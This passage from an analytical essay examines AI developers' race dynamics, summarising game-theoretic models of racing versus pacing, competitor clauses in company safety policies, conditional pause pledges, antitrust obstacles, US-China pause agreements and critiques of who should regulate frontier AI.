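People disagree about how a company's speed affects its rivals. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Both effects could be real, but a company can spread good practices without leading, so setting an example doesn't by itself justify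 being in the lead.

Recent releases suggest that when one developer slows down first, the others rarely stop. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, meanwhile, decided to delay its next training run. Tech Trenches found the decision in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, a month before the announcement that made headlines. Anthropic still released finished models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

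Google's releases show that a rival didn't slow down, but not that Anthropic's restraint made Google faster, because Google must have trained at least the first of these models before it could have read about the delay. They also don't suggest that one company's release persuades another to abandon its own. So s looks small for an ordinary new model, which weakens the case for hurrying. It might be much larger for the first superintelligence, if its owner could use it to stop everyone else.

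### Why racing companies take too much risk

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) cites their finding that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

In a simple example, two equal companies compete for a product worth 200 billion dollars to the winner. Skipping a safety check raises a company's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, which is worth 20 billion, but adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost each company 1 trillion. That added risk costs the company only 10 billion in expected value, so it skips the check whatever its rival does. When both skip it, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe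 has risen by 2 percentage points, which costs each company 20 billion in expected value. If the catastrophe would cost the world 100 trillion, the expected global loss is 2 trillion.

Tan studies an extreme version, in which the first company to deploy wins almost everything. The second gets almost nothing and still suffers if the first one's AI causes a catastrophe. Under some conditions, rational competitors deploy even though the expected result is negative once they allow for the risk. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The events of 2026 only partly support this prediction, since OpenAI did pause after its two incidents, but only for weeks.

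He proposes two remedies. The first is liability equal to twice the cost of ruin to each competitor. Even if ruin cost the invented developer only the 1 trillion dollars it owns, it would owe 2 trillion, which it could not pay. The second is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Sharing the prize avoids the problem of companies that can't pay, because the winner pays after it succeeds.

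Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can hold back safely if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Players in that model decide before the race begins, whereas in Tan's model the race is already under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate.

### When rivals can see each other stop

A company's restraint may matter more if its rival can see it and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance until they choose to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. This risk is step hazard because it disappears once both firms have stopped.

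At each moment, a firm weighs the percentage by which further development would raise its profits against the chance of losing them all. Suppose another month's progress would raise a monopolist's profits by 1 percent, but would raise those of a firm level with its rival by 4 percent, because it would also win the rival's customers. The monopolist stops when the risk of losing everything reaches 1 percent a month. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two competing firms stop no earlier than the monopolist and no later than a firm that believes its rival has frozen its technology, which in this example would stop when the risk reaches 4 percent a month.

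The upper limit depends on each firm seeing at once that the other has stopped. If detection is slow, each firm would rather stop second, and the frontier goes somewhat past the limit. If it is very slow, there are equilibria (patterns of behaviour that neither firm would gain by leaving on its own) in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust also matters if each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops. In a simplified version of the model, low trust always leads to disaster, while at a middling level of trust the firms may either stop at once or keep going until disaster. Faster detection can make things worse at that middling level, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first.

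*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) lets firms pause and resume development, and assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger, called state hazard, begins when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what that research can handle, and it continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4 percent a month if they raced and by 2 percent if they kept pace with safety. Pacing together is then worth more to them than racing if racing carries an effective hazard above 2 percent a month. But either firm might still gain by pulling ahead while the other waits, so this isn't enough to make pacing stable. In the paper's model, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both racing and pacing are possible when it is intermediate, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is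 high. Faster safety research also favours pacing, though even very fast research does not rule out a race.

This conflicts with Tan's conclusion that a worse catastrophe deters nobody. The two results differ because they treat the rival's response to restraint differently. In Tan's model, competitors expect the other side to deploy anyway, while in Fudenberg and Koh's they can watch each other and match restraint. Real companies can see each other's products but not the models they use internally. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds that such hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. OpenAI has published its perplexity scores, which it describes as competitively sensitive, and this helps a little by making its progress more visible to rivals.

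### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan's paper on racing quantifies the problem, using the same invented 18-month climb as his other work. Three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three own. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held every company to the same share of compute for capability research, set to maximise their joint payoff, the climb would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

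One reason companies race is that each gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own part of the danger it adds. Gan separates this effect from the contest for the prize. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If there were no prize to lose, a company would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest must account for the difference. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and 69 percent of it when that risk is 25 percent. The contest's share is smaller if the other effect is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, it is 65 percent at the higher risk and 44 percent at the lower.

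These shares depend on how Gan set up the model. He chose the strength of the contest so that companies would put half their compute into capability research, so whatever impatience and shared danger did not explain was attributed to the contest. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest produces that behaviour. By Gan's formula, the common rule would cut capability research from 50 percent of compute to about 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt and far more drastic than "69 months" suggests. The rule reflects only what the companies have at stake and leaves out the benefits to customers.

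The most useful result for a company deciding alone is that when it adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way and the industry gets part of the reduction in risk. Gan warns that this response depends on how the prize works, and that rivals may not slow down too. He concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds everyone.

Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace without any limit on speed. In practice, companies would publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could read what they published. Publishing dangerous methods could also help people who want to misuse them, so Gan's finding is more useful for explaining why companies race than as a policy to adopt.

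### A race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race. In pairs, 338 participants played a game of at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

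The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions made after the first round. If an opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high. Falling behind by one step raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third when both players had just chosen Safe. The evidence for this second effect is much weaker, because it only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.048) and misses it if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. The effect also seems to reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

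The experiment gave players incentives to hurry, as an AI race does, but players who took risks endangered only themselves, not their opponents or bystanders. The better-supported finding, that people respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices, gives a developer reason to doubt that its own speed has no effect on its rivals. It also means that a safe choice makes a safe response more likely.

### Clauses about competitors

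Some companies have written the argument about rivals into their safety policies. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's 2023 pledge to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety standards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

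One good reason for such clauses is honesty. A company that knows it would not stop while a rival overtakes it should not promise to stop, because governments and the public may rely on the promise. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter from the summer of 2026 in which Senator Bernie Sanders relied on such promises. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge and similar ones from Meta and OpenAI, and asked all three companies to keep them. Such clauses can also discourage a company from cutting corners, if it knows that doing so will not win it a lasting lead.

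The case against policies that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does is stronger when several companies have them, because the first careless release lets all the others relax theirs under their own policies. If three companies each take a step with an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3 percent. If each relaxes its safeguards and the risk per company rises to 4 percent, that chance is about 11.5 percent.

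A rival's careless release is also a weaker reason to relax safeguards than it appears. Releasing another unsafe model adds a second danger without removing the first. Relaxing safeguards helps only if it would draw users away from the dangerous model or give the more careful company influence it would use well. OpenAI's condition about overall risk points to the right test, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met. A better clause would name the rival and the evidence, require an outside reviewer to agree, and expire after a few months. It would also let the company move sooner before letting it weaken its safeguards.

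### Promises that depend on others

A clause can also commit a company to slow down if its rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

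In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism is fair when a promise depends on everyone. A company could make a more useful promise by naming the two or three rivals whose restraint it needs, the activity they would all stop, and the evidence it would accept as proof that they had stopped. With fewer parties, each could check the others more easily, and the deal would still hold if a reckless newcomer refused to join.

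Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, goes further and says no frontier company should be doing capability research now, even if its rivals continue. He thinks the danger is so great that this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If one company stops, he argues, others will find it easier to follow. thezvi did not think things had reached that point, but was much less sure of this than two weeks earlier. On the invented figures, Irving is right if the rival behaves as in the first or second row of the table, but wrong if it would take the developer's place.

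Anthropic's delay is a mild test of his idea. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company wants other developers to do the same. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI asked for shared standards and pointed to the cost of its own September pause, but did not announce a matching delay.

### Common rules for American companies

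In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter. According to Fist and Khan, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts expressed support.

Fist and Khan think preparation is worthwhile even for people who doubt the danger. If a crisis came and nobody had prepared, politicians might adopt something much cruder, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would also block harmless uses. Fist and Khan would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research in advance, and then steer chips and staff towards applying existing AI and making further automation safer.

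Companies that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from jointly restricting what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by thezvi, suggests an industry consortium with narrow exemptions from antitrust law, modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Its members could share safety practices, fund independent evaluators and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays. The exemptions have to be narrow because companies could use the same meetings to discuss prices or keep out newcomers.

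On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to safety controls and audits but does not address speed and carries no penalties. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. In his scenario, requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, five times the usual share, would still leave the risk at 53.6 percent, down from 75 percent. That reduction is large enough to make audits worth having if they led companies to do more safety work.

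OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds comes closer to a limit on speed. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. The limits on how far AI may surpass people could change as safeguards improve. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that rises only with evidence can still stop a company. But it is fair for now, because the proposal has no first threshold and nobody to enforce one.

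Amodei wants a law. Besides embedded evaluators and the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists three principles for it:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training or using a model internally, as well as before selling it.
- A government agency or authorised third party would test models and could block unacceptable ones.
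- Regulators could block training or use above set capability thresholds if safeguards had not kept up.

A law that binds every domestic company removes most of the penalty for being careful, which no pledge can do. It also addresses the manager's objection, since a domestic rival could not take the step during the wait, but it does not bind foreign companies.

### An agreement with China

If the United States slows its companies, a Chinese developer could catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. The follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped.

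In this scenario, some domestic rules lower the leader's own risk but raise the total risk if the follower keeps racing. A monthly risk ceiling and a delay on using new models for research both do this, because they slow the leader mostly at the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable models of its own. Requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety avoids much of this problem by spreading the delay over the whole period. Amodei's waiting period is similar to the delay on new models but shorter, so lawmakers should check whether it would also raise the total risk.

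Both countries would gain from pausing together, but each would be tempted to advance in secret. An agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheated later would have more compute and would reach the capability level where development was frozen sooner, leaving the other less time to respond.

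In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later. Once it drops below 6.89 months, the agreement is no longer worth what it takes to deter a secret advance.

| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
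| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

More evenly matched countries have less time. A follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. That 60-month pause is far longer than any in the table, so the plan would need much cheaper monitoring, more valuable cooperation or probably a limit on new chips as well.

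Gan assumed the value each country puts on winning and the cost of inspections, and he held the leader's own response time fixed. His dates are therefore illustrative, but the mechanism applies more generally. Any agreement that freezes capability but lets compute grow becomes easier to break over time, so negotiators should not assume that a pause that works in its first year will still work in its third. Inspection methods are also worth developing before anyone needs them, because halving the cost of inspections in the model makes the pause last more than a year longer.

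### Who benefits and who decides

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race when it asked for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Freedom Bunker reports a related complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says rules written with the help of companies that can afford large legal teams would shut others out.

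Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on the rule. A waiting period that starts whenever a company advances the frontier mainly slows the leader and gives followers time to catch up. Requirements for embedded evaluators and long safety documents favour companies that can pay for them. A law could limit this advantage by exempting developers well below the frontier and funding evaluations with a fee that rises with a company's compute. If the leader stands to gain from a rule, that is a reason to have others write it, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

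Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. A regulator might block a safe medical model, approve a dangerous one, or use its power against a company the government dislikes. These risks are good reasons for published criteria, appeals and time limits on any order, but not for leaving the decision to the companies, which also make mistakes and bear only a small part of the harm.

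Others think the proposed pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei answers that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He also wants the delay to be more than symbolic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

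The invented case partly supports the critics. After a 90-day wait, the risk would still be about 1.7 percent, and the developer would have to wait about ten and a half months before the step was worth taking for society. A fixed waiting period of two or three months would therefore be too short unless the agency used its power to extend it or blocked the model under the separate rule on capability thresholds.
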